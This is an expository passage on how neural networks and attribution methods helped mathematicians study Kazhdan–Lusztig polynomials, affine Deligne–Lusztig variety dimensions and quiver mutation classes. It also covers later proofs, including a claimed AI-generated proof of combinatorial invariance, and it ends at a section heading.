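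### The combinatorial invariance conjecture

Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured in the 1980s that the unlabelled Bruhat interval alone determines the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. If they are right, we could erase the ten strings from the example, keep only the nodes and arrows, and still work out $1+q$. The interval between 1032 and 3120 has the same unlabelled graph, and its polynomial is also $1+q$, as the conjecture implies.

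These two intervals also show what information we lose when we erase the labels. The four edges at the bottom are the reflections $(0,1)$, $(0,2)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,3)$ in the first interval, and $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$ in the second. Since the unlabeled graphs are identical, we can't tell from the graph alone which reflection an edge represents.

By 2021 mathematicians had proved the conjecture in several special cases, including all intervals that start at the identity. Davies and colleagues write that the remaining cases are hard in practice because the intervals with interesting polynomials are usually far too large to study by eye.

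### The dataset

The main dataset covers the symmetric groups up to $S_9$. $S_9$ has many billions of intervals, and most have simple polynomials, so a random sample would contain very few of the large coefficients that mathematicians understand least. The researchers therefore used known equivalences to remove redundant intervals, which left about 2.9 million in $S_9$. From these, they kept one interval for each distinct polynomial among graphs with the same number of nodes.

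The result was 24,322 pairwise non-isomorphic graphs for $S_9$, about one in 120 of the intervals that had survived the first reduction. The researchers used 80% for training and the rest for testing. The selection of graphs strongly favours rare polynomials. The polynomial 1, by far the most common in small groups, can appear at most once for each graph size. This is sensible for finding a formula that has to work in difficult cases, but the frequencies in the next steps describe this collection and not typical intervals.

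The network received only the graph and, for each node, the number of edges pointing into it and the number pointing out. Adding these two numbers gives the total number of edges at the node. By a known theorem, the network only had to check whether this total was the same at every node to recognise when a polynomial is 1.

### The network and the smaller graph

The model was a message-passing neural network, which operates on graphs. Each node holds a list of numbers, starting from its two edge counts. In each round, the network updates every node's list using messages computed from its neighbours' lists. All nodes share the same weights, so the result does not depend on the order in which they are stored. This suits a conjecture about unlabelled graphs.

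The network used lists of 128 numbers and four rounds of messages, sent in both directions along the edges. Information could therefore travel at most four edges, although two permutations in $S_9$ can be eight swaps apart. The network also had skip connections, which carry information past a round unchanged. It predicted each coefficient of the polynomial as a separate classification problem, with the coefficient's possible values as the classes.

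Davies and colleagues based this design on existing algorithms that compute the polynomials from labelled intervals. They could not use those algorithms directly, because the conjecture excludes labels, but the algorithms suggested what kind of calculation might be useful, including which nonlinear functions to use and which directions the messages should travel.

With the whole interval as input, the network predicted the coefficients with reasonable accuracy. The researchers saw this as some evidence for the conjecture, because the network can compute only fairly simple functions of the graph in four rounds of messages. They then tried other ways of presenting the interval and found that a particular subgraph worked significantly better. The subgraph idea came from a 2001 paper by Tom Braden and Robert MacPherson about computing related geometric quantities from graphs.

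The subgraph contains no information that the full interval lacks, so the improvement suggests that the network had difficulty finding the relevant part of a very large graph. Attribution had reduced the inputs in the knot project, but here established theory suggested the reduction, and the researchers used attribution for a different purpose.

### From gradients to reflections

They computed the scores as follows:

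1. Take an interval $G$ and one coefficient, and compute the loss $L$ of the trained network's prediction.
2. For every node $v$, compute the derivative of $L$ with respect to the node's input $x_v$.
3. Keep the nodes for which the absolute value of this derivative is above a threshold $C_k$:

$$S_G = \left\{v \in G \;:\; \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right| > C_k\right\}.$$

4. Restore the edges between the nodes that remain. This is the salient subgraph.
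5. Go back to the original permutations and look up which reflection each of these edges represents.
6. Combine the edges from all the intervals, and compare the share of each type of reflection with its share in the whole dataset.

The threshold was the 99th percentile of scores across the dataset, so on average one node in a hundred counted as salient. Because all the intervals share one threshold, some contribute many more salient nodes than others. Intervals the network gets wrong contribute a disproportionate share, since loss derivatives give more weight to those examples.

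The derivative measures the effect of slightly raising the recorded number of edges at a node while the edges themselves stay the same. This change is impossible, like that of the polyhedron that gained a vertex but no edges.

Step 5 makes different graphs comparable. The researchers sorted the reflections into types, two of which matter here. A simple reflection swaps two neighbouring positions. An extremal reflection swaps the first or last position with any other. $S_9$ has 36 reflections, of which 8 are simple and 15 are extremal, with $(0,1)$ and $(7,8)$ counted in both types.

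Simple reflections were less common in the salient subgraphs than in the dataset, and extremal reflections were more common. The shortage of simple reflections was not very surprising, because the definition of the polynomials treats them differently from other reflections. Davies and colleagues at first had no such explanation for the excess of extremal reflections, which appeared when the network was predicting the coefficients of $q^3$ and $q^4$. Mathematicians understand these coefficients less well than those of lower powers.

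The network's input did not include the names of the reflections, and they cannot be worked out from it. In the ten-node example, we can rotate the graph to move any of the four nodes just above the bottom to the place of any other, so the network must give all four the same score. In the interval from 0213 their edges to the bottom are all extremal, but in the interval from 1032 one of them, $(1,2)$, is not. The network cannot respond to this difference. An excess across the whole dataset can arise only if extremal edges tend to lie in distinctive places in the larger graphs and the network is sensitive to those places.

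The analysts supplied the labels and categories, so they could find a pattern only if it matched a distinction they already had. If the network had relied on a part of the graph that didn't correspond to any familiar type of reflection, the same comparison might have shown no pattern.

### What ten retrainings establish

The researchers trained the model ten times to check that the pattern was not an accident of one training run. They compared each edge type's share of the salient subgraphs with its share of ten random samples of the same size from the dataset. They used a two-sample $t$-test, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its random error.

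| Type of edge | $t$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 25.7 | $4.0\times10^{-10}$ |
| Extremal | −13.8 | $1.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| Other | −3.2 | 0.01 |

A positive $t$ means the type is more common in the dataset, and a negative $t$ means it is more common in the salient subgraphs. The results also held for thresholds from the 95th percentile, which keeps five times as many nodes, to the 99.5th, which keeps half as many. Davies and colleagues report that the significance did not depend on the model's settings either.

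If the retrained models and the random samples varied equally, a $t$ of 13.8 would give a $P$ of about $5\times10^{-11}$. The published $P$ is larger, which fits a version of the test that allows unequal spreads, with almost all the variation in one group. That group is presumably the retrained models, because large random samples from the same dataset should hardly differ.

On that assumption, with ten runs, the difference is $t/\sqrt{10}$ times the standard deviation between training runs, which gives 8.1 standard deviations for simple edges, 4.4 for extremal edges and 1.0 for the rest. The excess of extremal edges was therefore well outside the normal variation between runs, which largely removes the worry that a picture from one trained model would look different in another run.

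However, as with the knots, retraining measures only the randomness of training. Training forty networks instead of ten would roughly double $t$ without adding any intervals to the 24,322. The tiny $P$-values mean that further networks trained in the same way would almost certainly show the same pattern, but they do not measure how likely the pattern is to hold in $S_{10}$ or with a different kind of network.

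The choice of comparison also matters, because random edges from the dataset are spread throughout the intervals, while salient nodes may cluster near the top or the bottom. A simple reflection changes the length by exactly 1, so it cannot connect nodes at very different heights. If the salient nodes lay at a few widely separated heights, simple edges would be scarce among them even if the network had learned nothing about the polynomials. A better comparison would use random nodes with the same heights as the salient ones, or the salient nodes of an untrained network, but the published methods describe neither.

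The shares of the three edge types add up to 100%, so the three tests are not independent, and a shortage of simple edges must produce an excess elsewhere. The excess did not have to fall mainly on the extremal edges, but it did, and they stand out from the variation between runs much more clearly than the remaining edges do.

The researchers may have chosen the extremal category after looking at the results. The paper includes a grid showing the excess for every reflection $(i,j)$ in one trained model, and extremal reflections lie along the edges of such a grid. If the researchers first noticed the pattern there, the retrainings fairly tested whether it would recur in new runs, but not in new data. This is reasonable checking for a hint about where to look, and the mathematicians used the statistics only as a hint.

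### Splitting the interval in two

The pattern raised the question of what is special about extremal reflections. Blundell and colleagues answer it with a construction that groups permutations by the position of the entry 0. They label a swap by the two entries exchanged rather than by their positions. Replacing every permutation with its inverse converts one convention to the other without changing the graphs or polynomials.

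If we delete every edge that moves the entry 0, the interval falls into pieces. Within each piece, the 0 stays in one place while the other $N-1$ entries move. The piece $L$ that contains the bottom permutation $x$ has the same structure as an interval in the smaller group $S_{N-1}$. Every edge that leads into $L$ from the rest of the interval swaps 0 with another entry, so it is extremal. Blundell and colleagues remark that saliency analysis had marked these edges as the most important, and that this was "our initial motivation for considering $L$".

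A hypercube generalises the square and the cube to any number of dimensions. Any set of edges that enter the same node of $L$ from outside forms the lowest corner of a hypercube in the interval, provided that none of their starting points is above or below another. The name "hypercube decomposition" comes from this unusual property.

In the ten-node example, $L$ consists of the four permutations that start with 0, namely 0213, 0231, 0312 and 0321. Removing the 0 from each gives an interval in the group of permutations of three numbers. Two edges enter 0213 from outside $L$, from 1203 and 2013. Both also have an edge from 2103, which completes a square, the two-dimensional hypercube.

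### The formula

The formula uses a modified version of the polynomial. Let $d$ be the difference between the lengths of $y$ and $x$, and define

$$\partial P_{x,y}(q) = \frac{P_{x,y}(q) - q^{d}P_{x,y}(q^{-1})}{1-q}.$$

Despite the notation, this is not an ordinary derivative. It contains the same information as $P_{x,y}$ but is easier to work with. The theorem states that

$$\partial P_{x,y} = \text{inductive piece} + \text{hypercube piece},$$

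where the inductive piece comes from $L$ and the hypercube piece from the hypercubes at $x$. Both use only the polynomials of smaller intervals inside $[x,y]$, whereas the traditional recursion may need polynomials from outside it.

To compute the hypercube piece, let $E$ be the set of edges that arrive at $x$ from outside $L$. For each non-empty subset $I$ of $E$, let $\theta(I)$ be the highest corner of the hypercube that $I$ forms. (If some of the starting points in $I$ lie below others, we use only the highest ones.) Then add up

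$$\widetilde Q(q) = \sum_{\varnothing\neq I\subseteq E}(q-1)^{|I|-1}P_{\theta(I),y}(q),$$

and reverse the order of the coefficients by taking $q^{d-1}\,\widetilde Q(q^{-1})$.

For the ten-node interval, $d$ is 3 and all the smaller polynomials are 1. The two single edges contribute 1 each and the pair contributes $q-1$, so

$$\widetilde Q = 1 + 1 + (q-1) = 1+q,$$

and the hypercube piece is $q^2(1+q^{-1}) = q+q^2$. In this case the inductive piece is simply the modified polynomial of $L$. The polynomial of $L$ is 1 and its top and bottom differ in length by 2, which gives $(1-q^2)/(1-q) = 1+q$. The total is

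$$\partial P_{x,y} = (1+q) + (q+q^2) = 1+2q+q^2.$$

Multiplying this by $1-q$ gives $1+q-q^2-q^3$. The degree of $P_{x,y}$ is at most $(d-1)/2$, which is 1 here, so $P_{x,y}$ is the sum of the first two terms, $1+q$, as expected.

In the larger interval from 10243 to 41230, the inductive piece combines the modified polynomials of two smaller intervals to give $1+3q+3q^2+q^3$. The hypercube piece is $q^2+2q^3+q^4$. Their sum is $1+3q+4q^2+3q^3+q^4$, from which the same procedure gives $P_{x,y} = 1+2q+q^2$.

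The proof is geometric and starts from the fact that the coefficients of $\partial P_{x,y}$ count the independent holes of different dimensions in a certain space, with a suitable definition of "hole" for spaces with sharp points. For the ten-node interval, the space is the product of two ordinary spheres, and the counts are 1, 2 and 1. Blundell and colleagues cut the space into two parts that match the hypercubes and $L$, then show that the counts for the parts add up with no cancellation. The network contributed to the choice of $L$, but the proof does not refer to the network.

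The theorem applies to every coefficient, whereas the attribution effect was present for $q^3$ and $q^4$. The theorem also does not show how the network made its predictions. The network could have been sensitive to the places where hypercubes meet $L$ without computing anything like the formula. Retraining on a graph without the extremal edges, or on one with only those edges and $L$, would have tested this more directly.

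### The stronger conjecture

The theorem does not settle combinatorial invariance, because finding $L$ requires knowing where the 0 is, and the unlabelled graph does not show this. Trying every possible labelling would not obviously help either. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (2024) points out that two intervals with the same unlabelled graph can have differently shaped pieces $L$.

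Blundell and colleagues therefore looked for a definition that uses only the graph. They call a part $J$ of the interval a hypercube decomposition if it meets three conditions:

- $J$ consists of some node below the top and everything beneath that node.
- Whenever $J$ contains two edges of a diamond that share a node, it contains the whole diamond. (A diamond is a square of four nodes with one at the top and one at the bottom.)
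- At every node of $J$, the edges that arrive from outside form hypercubes in the way described above.

$L$ always meets these conditions, but many intervals also have other hypercube decompositions. When the researchers tried the formula on those, it kept giving the right polynomial, so they conjectured that it always does. The conjecture would imply combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups. It would also let us calculate the polynomial from an unlabelled interval by finding any hypercube decomposition, at least one of which must exist because $L$ is one, and applying the formula.

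The researchers checked the conjecture on every hypercube decomposition of every interval in the groups up to $S_7$, about three million intervals, and on more than a million non-isomorphic intervals from $S_8$ and $S_9$. This is strong evidence for small groups. The slope conjecture for knots had also passed millions of tests before it failed, but those tests sampled an infinite collection, while the check up to $S_7$ was exhaustive. The researchers also outlined a route to a general proof by showing that their conjecture would follow from a specific property of the geometric spaces.

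The method does not extend to every case of the conjecture of Lusztig and Dyer, which covers all Coxeter groups, a larger family that includes the symmetry groups of regular solids. In the symmetry group of the icosahedron, one interval has no hypercube decomposition. Its graph is like the ten-node example but has five nodes in each middle row.

Davis, who thought conventional statistics would have been enough for the knot result, accepted that deep learning had played a much larger part in this one. He still considered its use similar in kind to what experimental mathematicians had done with computers for decades, and he doubted that what made it useful here would carry over to many other problems. The larger role of deep learning is hard to dispute, because nobody could have run a regression on graphs of this size without first deciding which features to measure, and the researchers were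 still trying to find the useful ones.

### Partial results from 2023 to 2026

Several mathematicians took up hypercube decompositions. Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz adapted them to prove combinatorial invariance for elementary intervals in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023). In 2024 they proved the stronger conjecture, that every hypercube decomposition gives the right answer, for lower intervals, which start at the identity. Mathematicians already knew that combinatorial invariance holds for lower intervals, but this was the first substantial class for which anyone had proved the stronger conjecture.

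Mario Marietti and his collaborators looked for a version that would be easier to prove. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) defines a special kind of hypercube decomposition, called "amazing", and reduces the problem for symmetric groups to a statement about graphs that doesn't involve the polynomials. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) continues this work for decompositions like $L$.

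In January 2026 Barkley, Gaetz and Thomas Lam took a different approach, considering one coefficient at a time. In *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, they proved that the unlabelled interval determines the coefficient of $q$ for all Coxeter groups. When the top and bottom of an interval differ in length by at most 4, the polynomial has degree at most 1 and constant term 1, so this coefficient determines the whole polynomial. They also proved the full conjecture for differences of up to 6. Attribution had shown the extremal pattern for the coefficients of $q^3$ and $q^4$, which first appear at differences of 7 and 9.

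Another line of work uses special matchings, which pair each element of an interval with a neighbour directly above or below it, subject to a condition on the order. A special matching leads to a recursion for the polynomials. Francesco Brenti conjectured that this recursion works for every interval in a symmetric group that has a special matching, and Marietti's *Special Matchings, Brenti's Conjecture, and the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture* (2026) addresses this conjecture. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) states the recursion as a theorem and extends the method to some intervals that have no special matching. Its algorithm needs only the unlabelled graph and covers every interval whose bottom permutation has length 0 or 1. AI systems have also been used to study these polynomials, including *PatternMiner* (2026),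 which uses language models to train and interpret small networks.

### OpenAI's proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. One presents a proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture. *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (2026) cites this manuscript with the date 24 September. The model worked very differently from the 2021 project. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single AI agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results in the collection. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

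Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems, and it withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) still included the proof of combinatorial invariance that day.

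Specialists have been cautious about the OpenAI manuscript. Caselli and Marietti, who had almost finished their paper when it was released, call it a claimed proof and say their own approach is of interest whatever the manuscript's eventual status. In November, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) still described it as a manuscript that claims to prove the conjecture, in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*. When they discuss the manuscript, neither group describes its method or mentions hypercube decompositions.

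Esposito and colleagues add that a stronger statement, the flip combinatorial invariance conjecture, remains open. Paths from the bottom of an interval to the top are grouped into classes, with two paths in the same class if repeatedly replacing a single intermediate node can turn one into the other. Under the conjecture, the number of paths in a class whose reflections appear in increasing order depends only on the unlabelled structure of the class. They prove that this structure determines whether the number is 1.

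A proof of combinatorial invariance would settle only part of the 2021 hypercube conjecture. Let $J$ be a hypercube decomposition in an unlabelled interval. If some labelling of the interval with permutations turns $J$ into the piece $L$, the 2021 theorem shows that the formula gives the correct polynomial for that labelling. Combinatorial invariance would then imply that every other labelling has the same polynomial, so the formula would work for $J$. But some hypercube decompositions may not correspond to $L$ under any labelling, and neither result implies that the formula is correct for those. That part of the conjecture appears to be still open outside special cases such as lower intervals.

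## Two cases with a known answer to recover: affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties and quiver mutation

When Davies and colleagues scored the inputs of their networks, the theorems that would follow were still unknown, so they had no right answer to compare the scores with. Two later projects allow that comparison because mathematicians had already solved part of each problem. In one, researchers predicted the dimension of affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties, for which a formula had existed since 2012. In the other, researchers trained a network to sort quivers, which are directed graphs, into classes and asked which edges it relied on.

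### A dimension and a formula for it

Affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties are geometric objects that number theorists use to study more complicated spaces called Shimura varieties. Dong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning assisted exploration for affine Deligne-Lusztig varieties*, worked mainly with the varieties that belong to $SL_5$, a group of 5×5 matrices with determinant 1. Two pieces of data, $w$ and $b$, determine each variety:

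- $w$ consists of two permutations $x$ and $y$ of five numbers and a list $m$ of five whole numbers that never increase and add up to 0.
- $b$ has a Newton point $\nu$, a list of five fractions that also never increase and add up to 0.

For some pairs the variety is empty. Otherwise it has a dimension (1 for a curve, 2 for a surface), which a known algorithm finds by repeatedly replacing $w$ with a shorter element. The algorithm does not give a formula for the dimension.

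The length $\ell$ of a permutation is its number of inversions, as before, and the length of $w$ is

$$\ell(w) = 4m_1 + 2m_2 - 2m_4 - 4m_5 + \ell(x) - \ell(y).$$

In 2012 Xuhua He, one of the authors of the machine-learning study, introduced the virtual dimension,

$$d = \tfrac12\big[\ell(w) + \ell(yx) - (4\nu_1 + 2\nu_2 - 2\nu_4 - 4\nu_5) - \text{def}(b)\big].$$

Here $yx$ means $x$ followed by $y$, and the defect $\text{def}(b)$ is a correction that is zero when all the entries of $\nu$ are whole numbers. Xuhua He proved that the true dimension is at most $d$, and equals $d$ when the entries of $m$ are far enough apart and $m$ is large enough compared with $\nu$.

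For example, in $SL_3$, suppose $m = (1,1,-2)$, $x$ is the identity, and $y$ has two inversions. The coefficients are 2, 0 and −2, so $\ell(w) = 2 + 4 - 2 = 4$. If $\nu$ is zero, $d = (4+2)/2 = 3$. If $\nu = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$, the bracket with $\nu$ equals 3 and the defect is 1, so $d = (4+2-3-1)/2 = 1$. The researchers' program, which uses the algorithm, finds the same two dimensions.

### Recovering the formula from regression weights

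The researchers tried to recover the part of the formula that depends on $w$, keeping $b$ trivial so that the terms with $\nu$ and the defect vanish. They drew 5,000 random elements $w$ and trained neural networks of nine sizes to predict the dimension. All nine had errors between 0.51 and 0.53. Since larger networks did not help, the researchers guessed that a linear model might be nearly enough. From then on they used the linear model's weights as importance scores, as Carifio and colleagues had done with gauge groups.

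| Elements $w$ | Inputs | Weight that stood out | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The entries of $m$ in an order set by $x$, one permutation that combines $x$ and $y$, two lengths | – | 0.65 |
| Entries of $m$ all different | $m$, each possible inversion of $x$ and $y^{-1}$, three lengths | $\ell(w)$: 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Also $x$ trivial | Each possible inversion of $y^{-1}$, and $\ell(y)$ | $\ell(y)$: 0.42 | 0.30 |
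| The same, fitted with absolute values | The same | $\ell(y)$: 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Entries of $m$ all different, any $x$ | Six lengths built from $x$ and $y$ | $\ell(yx)$: 0.46 | 0.13 |

After the second row, the researchers took the weight on $\ell(w)$ to be one half, subtracted $\tfrac12\ell(w)$ from the dimension, and trained the later models on the remainder. In the last row, the weights on the other five lengths were all between −0.05 and 0.04. Rounding the weight on $\ell(yx)$ from 0.46 to one half and adding back $\tfrac12\ell(w)$ gives $\tfrac12[\ell(w)+\ell(yx)]$, the virtual dimension for trivial $b$.

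The move from 0.42 to 0.50 shows how much the fitting method can affect a weight. The length $\ell(y)$ is the sum of ten other inputs, each recording whether $y^{-1}$ has a particular inversion, so the model can divide the same weight between $\ell(y)$ and those inputs in many ways. Dong and colleagues had used a penalty that encourages dividing it. But even with $\ell(y)$ as the only input and no penalty, the weight was still below 0.50, at 0.47, probably because the dimension sometimes falls below the formula's value but never rises above it. These exceptions pull down a fit that minimises squared errors, but they need not affect one that minimises absolute errors as long as they are a minority.

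The fitting does not rely on knowing the virtual dimension formula, as Dong and colleagues say of their whole method, but the choice of examples and inputs draws heavily on the theory around the formula. Experts already knew that it helps to split $w$ into $x$, $m$ and $y$, and to start with trivial $x$. The researchers also supplied $\ell(yx)$, as one of six candidates. No weighting of the earlier inputs could have produced it, because some inversions of $x$ and $y$ cancel when we combine the permutations, and the number that cancel depends on both permutations.

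The published account also leaves out how to recover the terms that depend on $b$, which the researchers describe as easier to find. Ju and Dong write in their survey, which shares an author with the study, that the formula was "independently rediscovered". "Independently" seems too strong because the person who introduced the formula was on the team.

### Comparing gradients with the right answer

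In another experiment, Dong and colleagues used gradient saliency on neural networks with 46 inputs, this time allowing any $b$. The inputs included each possible inversion of $yx$ and a whole-number approximation to $\nu$, written $\lfloor\nu\rfloor$. We can work out what the scores should be for a network that has learned the virtual dimension. The defect equals $4\nu_1+2\nu_2-2\nu_4-4\nu_5$ minus the same expression for $\lfloor\nu\rfloor$, so

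$$d = \tfrac12\ell(w) + \tfrac12\ell(yx) - (4\nu_1 + 2\nu_2 - 2\nu_4 - 4\nu_5) + \tfrac12\big(4\lfloor\nu\rfloor_1 + 2\lfloor\nu\rfloor_2 - 2\lfloor\nu\rfloor_4 - 4\lfloor\nu\rfloor_5\big).$$

The formula is linear in these inputs, so its derivatives are its coefficients. The table compares their absolute values with the measured scores, averaged over 100 trainings of each network.

| Input | Formula | Network with one hidden layer | Network with three |
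|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_5$ | 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 | 4.19, 2.08, 0.05, 2.07, 4.19 | 4.22, 2.03, 0.29, 2.03, 4.22 |
| $\lfloor\nu\rfloor_1,\dots,\lfloor\nu\rfloor_5$ | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 2.01, 1.00, 0.05, 1.01, 2.02 | 2.01, 1.02, 0.14, 1.00, 2.00 |
| $\ell(w)$ | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Each inversion of $yx$ | 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.37 | 0.40 to 0.47 |
| $m_1,\dots,m_5$ | 0 | 0.06 to 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
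| Each inversion of $x$ or $y^{-1}$ | 0 | 0.03 to 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

The first two rows agree remarkably well. Someone who did not know the formula could have read these coefficients from the scores, apart from their signs. (The study defines the scores as derivatives of the loss. They match the derivatives of the output, which is what we would expect if the loss was the absolute error.)

The last two rows should be zero but are not. Part of the reason is probably that the inputs overlap, as they did for the knots, since $\ell(w)$ is a combination of $m$, $\ell(x)$ and $\ell(y)$. The five entries of $m$ also add up to 0, so a network can add any multiple of their sum to its prediction without changing the prediction on any real example. That term would contribute the same amount to all five derivatives. The network may also need these inputs for cases where the formula is wrong.

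The formula gives the exact dimension for 64.8% of the non-empty pairs in the data, while the larger network was right for 92.1%, so the network had learned a good deal about the exceptions. But the exceptions hardly affect its average attribution scores, which mostly reflect the simple linear part. To study them, the researchers trained new networks to predict only whether the formula is exact. The most accurate one reached 96.7%, and two inversions of $yx$ were among its highest-scoring inputs. This agreed with earlier theorems that the formula is exact when $yx$ is simple enough, but it did not lead to a new condition.

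The researchers grouped the elements $w$ by the length of $yx$ and calculated the share of each group for which the formula fails for at least one $b$. This share was zero at lengths 0, 1 and 2, then rose steadily from 11% at length 3 to 49% at length 10, the maximum length.

### Higher accuracy, flatter scores

To predict which varieties are empty, the researchers trained three models on 8.7 million pairs. About 64% of these pairs give an empty variety, so always answering "empty" would be right that often. A linear support vector machine reached 78% accuracy, a network with one hidden layer 87%, and a network with three layers 95%.

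In all three models, the inversion of $yx$ between the first and last positions was the most important. In the linear model, its weight was four times the next largest among the inversions of $yx$. Its score was about 2.4 times the next largest in the one-layer network, but only 15% larger in the three-layer network. Dong and colleagues found the scores of the most accurate network hard to interpret. They suggest that this is partly because the true answer jumps between "empty" and "not empty", while derivatives describe a smooth approximation.

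They also found an important input that had a score near zero. The task was to count the components of greatest dimension in each variety, treating components as the same if a natural group of symmetries moves one to the other. In some cases, this count is known to equal a weight multiplicity, a whole number from representation theory. The researchers included the weight multiplicity as an input and trained on 2.0 million pairs for which the virtual dimension is exact. It scored 0.02 in the smaller network and 0.03 in the larger, at or near the bottom of each list, and removing it barely changed the accuracy.

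When Dong and colleagues restricted the data to 43,986 pairs with trivial $y$, the score rose to 0.29 and 0.28, at the top of both lists. They call this mysterious and suspect that their limited data may be part of the explanation. The number's range of values could also matter, as with $\lambda$ in the knot problem. The researchers noticed the discrepancy only because they already knew the multiplicity was relevant. On an unsolved problem, the low score in the larger dataset could have led someone to discard it.

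### The new lower bound

The new theorem began when the researchers computed the gap between the virtual and true dimensions for all 3,119,946 non-empty pairs with $\ell(w)$ below 30. The gap was 0 for 65% of them, 1 for 30% and 2 for 5%. It was 3 for 9,885 pairs, 4 for 284, and never larger. They conjectured that the gap has a small upper limit that does not depend on $w$ or $b$.

The regression had led them to the virtual dimension, so it had some part in the conjecture. But the virtual dimension was already in the literature, and anyone who knew it could have made the same count without training a model. The data for $SL_5$ also could not show how the limit depends on the size of the matrices. The theorem gives the exact largest gap for $SL_n$:

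$$\max(d - \dim) = \begin{cases} k(k-1) & \text{if } n = 2k,\\ k^2 & \text{if } n = 2k+1.\end{cases}$$

For $n = 5$ this is 4, as in the data. Since the dimension is never more than $d$, we now know it to within 4 for every non-empty variety of $SL_5$, however long $w$ is. Dong and colleagues also proved a version for a much wider class of groups.

The proof uses recent results from the field:

1. For each $w$, a theorem from arithmetic geometry shows that the gap is largest for one particular $b$, the most common one in a precise sense.
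2. For that $b$, a formula by Felix Schremmer, another of the authors, makes the gap half the difference between $\ell(yx)$ and the length of a shortest path in a graph whose nodes are permutations. There are only finitely many permutations, so the gap must have an upper limit.
3. Each step in the graph swaps two entries, so the path cannot be shorter than the number of swaps needed. Using this, the researchers show that the worst case to consider is the permutation that reverses all the entries. For five entries, the reversal has 10 inversions and takes 2 swaps, which gives a limit of $(10-2)/2 = 4$.
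4. An explicit example reaches the limit. For $SL_5$ it has $m = (4,2,0,-2,-4)$ and $\ell(w) = 30$, just outside the dataset, although some shorter elements in the data had already reached 4.

Qingchao Yu, who also worked on this study, had solved a very similar maximisation problem with Xuhua He in 2021. The team therefore had most of the tools it needed before it arrived at the conjecture. In an October 2023 talk with the same title as the paper, Schremmer said the theorem was found with the machine-learning method and proved with classical tools.

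### Quivers and mutation

The other project concerns quivers, which are directed graphs. Two vertices may have several arrows between them, but no arrow starts and ends at the same vertex, and no two arrows between the same vertices point in opposite directions. He, Jenne and colleagues (2024), in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, studied an operation called mutation, which comes from the theory of cluster algebras. (The first author is Jesse He, not Xuhua He.) To mutate a quiver at a vertex $j$:

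1. For every path $i \to j \to k$, add an arrow $i \to k$.
2. Reverse every arrow that starts or ends at $j$.
3. Delete any pairs of opposite arrows that this has created.

To mutate the path $1 \to 2 \to 3$ at 2, we add $1 \to 3$, then reverse the two original arrows to get $2 \to 1$ and $3 \to 2$. The result is a triangle, $1 \to 3 \to 2 \to 1$. If we mutate at 2 again, we add $3 \to 1$, which cancels $1 \to 3$, and reversing the other two arrows restores the original path. Mutating twice at the same vertex always restores the quiver.

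Two quivers are mutation equivalent if a series of mutations turns one into the other. This is hard to decide in general, because after a few mutations a quiver may look nothing like the original. But mathematicians have found simple tests for some classes. Type A contains every quiver we can reach by mutating a path, including the triangle above. Type D starts from a path with a fork at one end, and type D̃ from a path with a fork at both ends.

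A 2008 theorem by Aslak Buan and Dagfinn Vatne describes type A. Among other conditions, every cycle must be a triangle whose arrows all run the same way round, and two triangles cannot share an arrow. Vatne described type D in 2010. Each quiver of type D has a core of one of four kinds, with type A pieces attached:

- a fork;
- two triangles that share an arrow;
- a square whose arrows all run the same way round;
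- a directed cycle with optional triangles on its sides.

A single mutation produces the core with two triangles. We start with $a \to c$, $b \to c$ and $c \to d$, the smallest quiver of type D. Mutating at $c$ adds $a \to d$ and $b \to d$ and reverses the other arrows, which gives the triangles $a \to d \to c \to a$ and $b \to d \to c \to b$. They share the arrow $d \to c$, so the quiver cannot be of type A.

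### The network and the edge scores

He and colleagues trained a graph neural network on about 70,000 quivers to recognise six types. The network had four layers, with separate messages for incoming and outgoing arrows. The training set contained every quiver of types A, D and D̃ with 7 to 10 vertices. The network correctly classified 99.2% of the test quivers, which had 11 vertices. This accuracy on a size absent from the training set suggests that the network had learned features of the types rather than memorised examples. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* uses a smaller version of this test, with 800 training quivers of types A and D.

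To find out which edges mattered, He and colleagues used PGExplainer instead of gradients. PGExplainer trains a second, small network that takes the classifier's final representations of an edge's two endpoints and returns a score between 0 and 1. This network is trained to give high scores to a small set of edges that is enough to keep the classifier's answer roughly the same. The scores therefore pick out a subgraph, whereas Davies and colleagues had scored the nodes of Bruhat intervals.

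In quivers of type D, the high scores fell on the cores described in Vatne's theorem. The final version of *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* also reports a test in which deleting the high-scoring edges from quivers of type D changed the network's prediction to type A for 46.5% of them. This fits the theorem, because the pieces attached to the core are of type A. However, deleting edges can disconnect a quiver, and the network had never trained on disconnected quivers, so the result is not a clean measure of the edges' importance.

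The network's labels gave only the type, so it had to learn the features of the cores itself. But He and colleagues knew Vatne's theorem from the start. They chose a network design that is good at recognising subgraphs because earlier classifications had relied on particular subgraphs. They then chose PGExplainer, an explanation method that returns subgraphs. It would have highlighted some edges even if the network had used something else, such as a count spread over the whole quiver.

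### Type D̃ and an answer the researchers did not know

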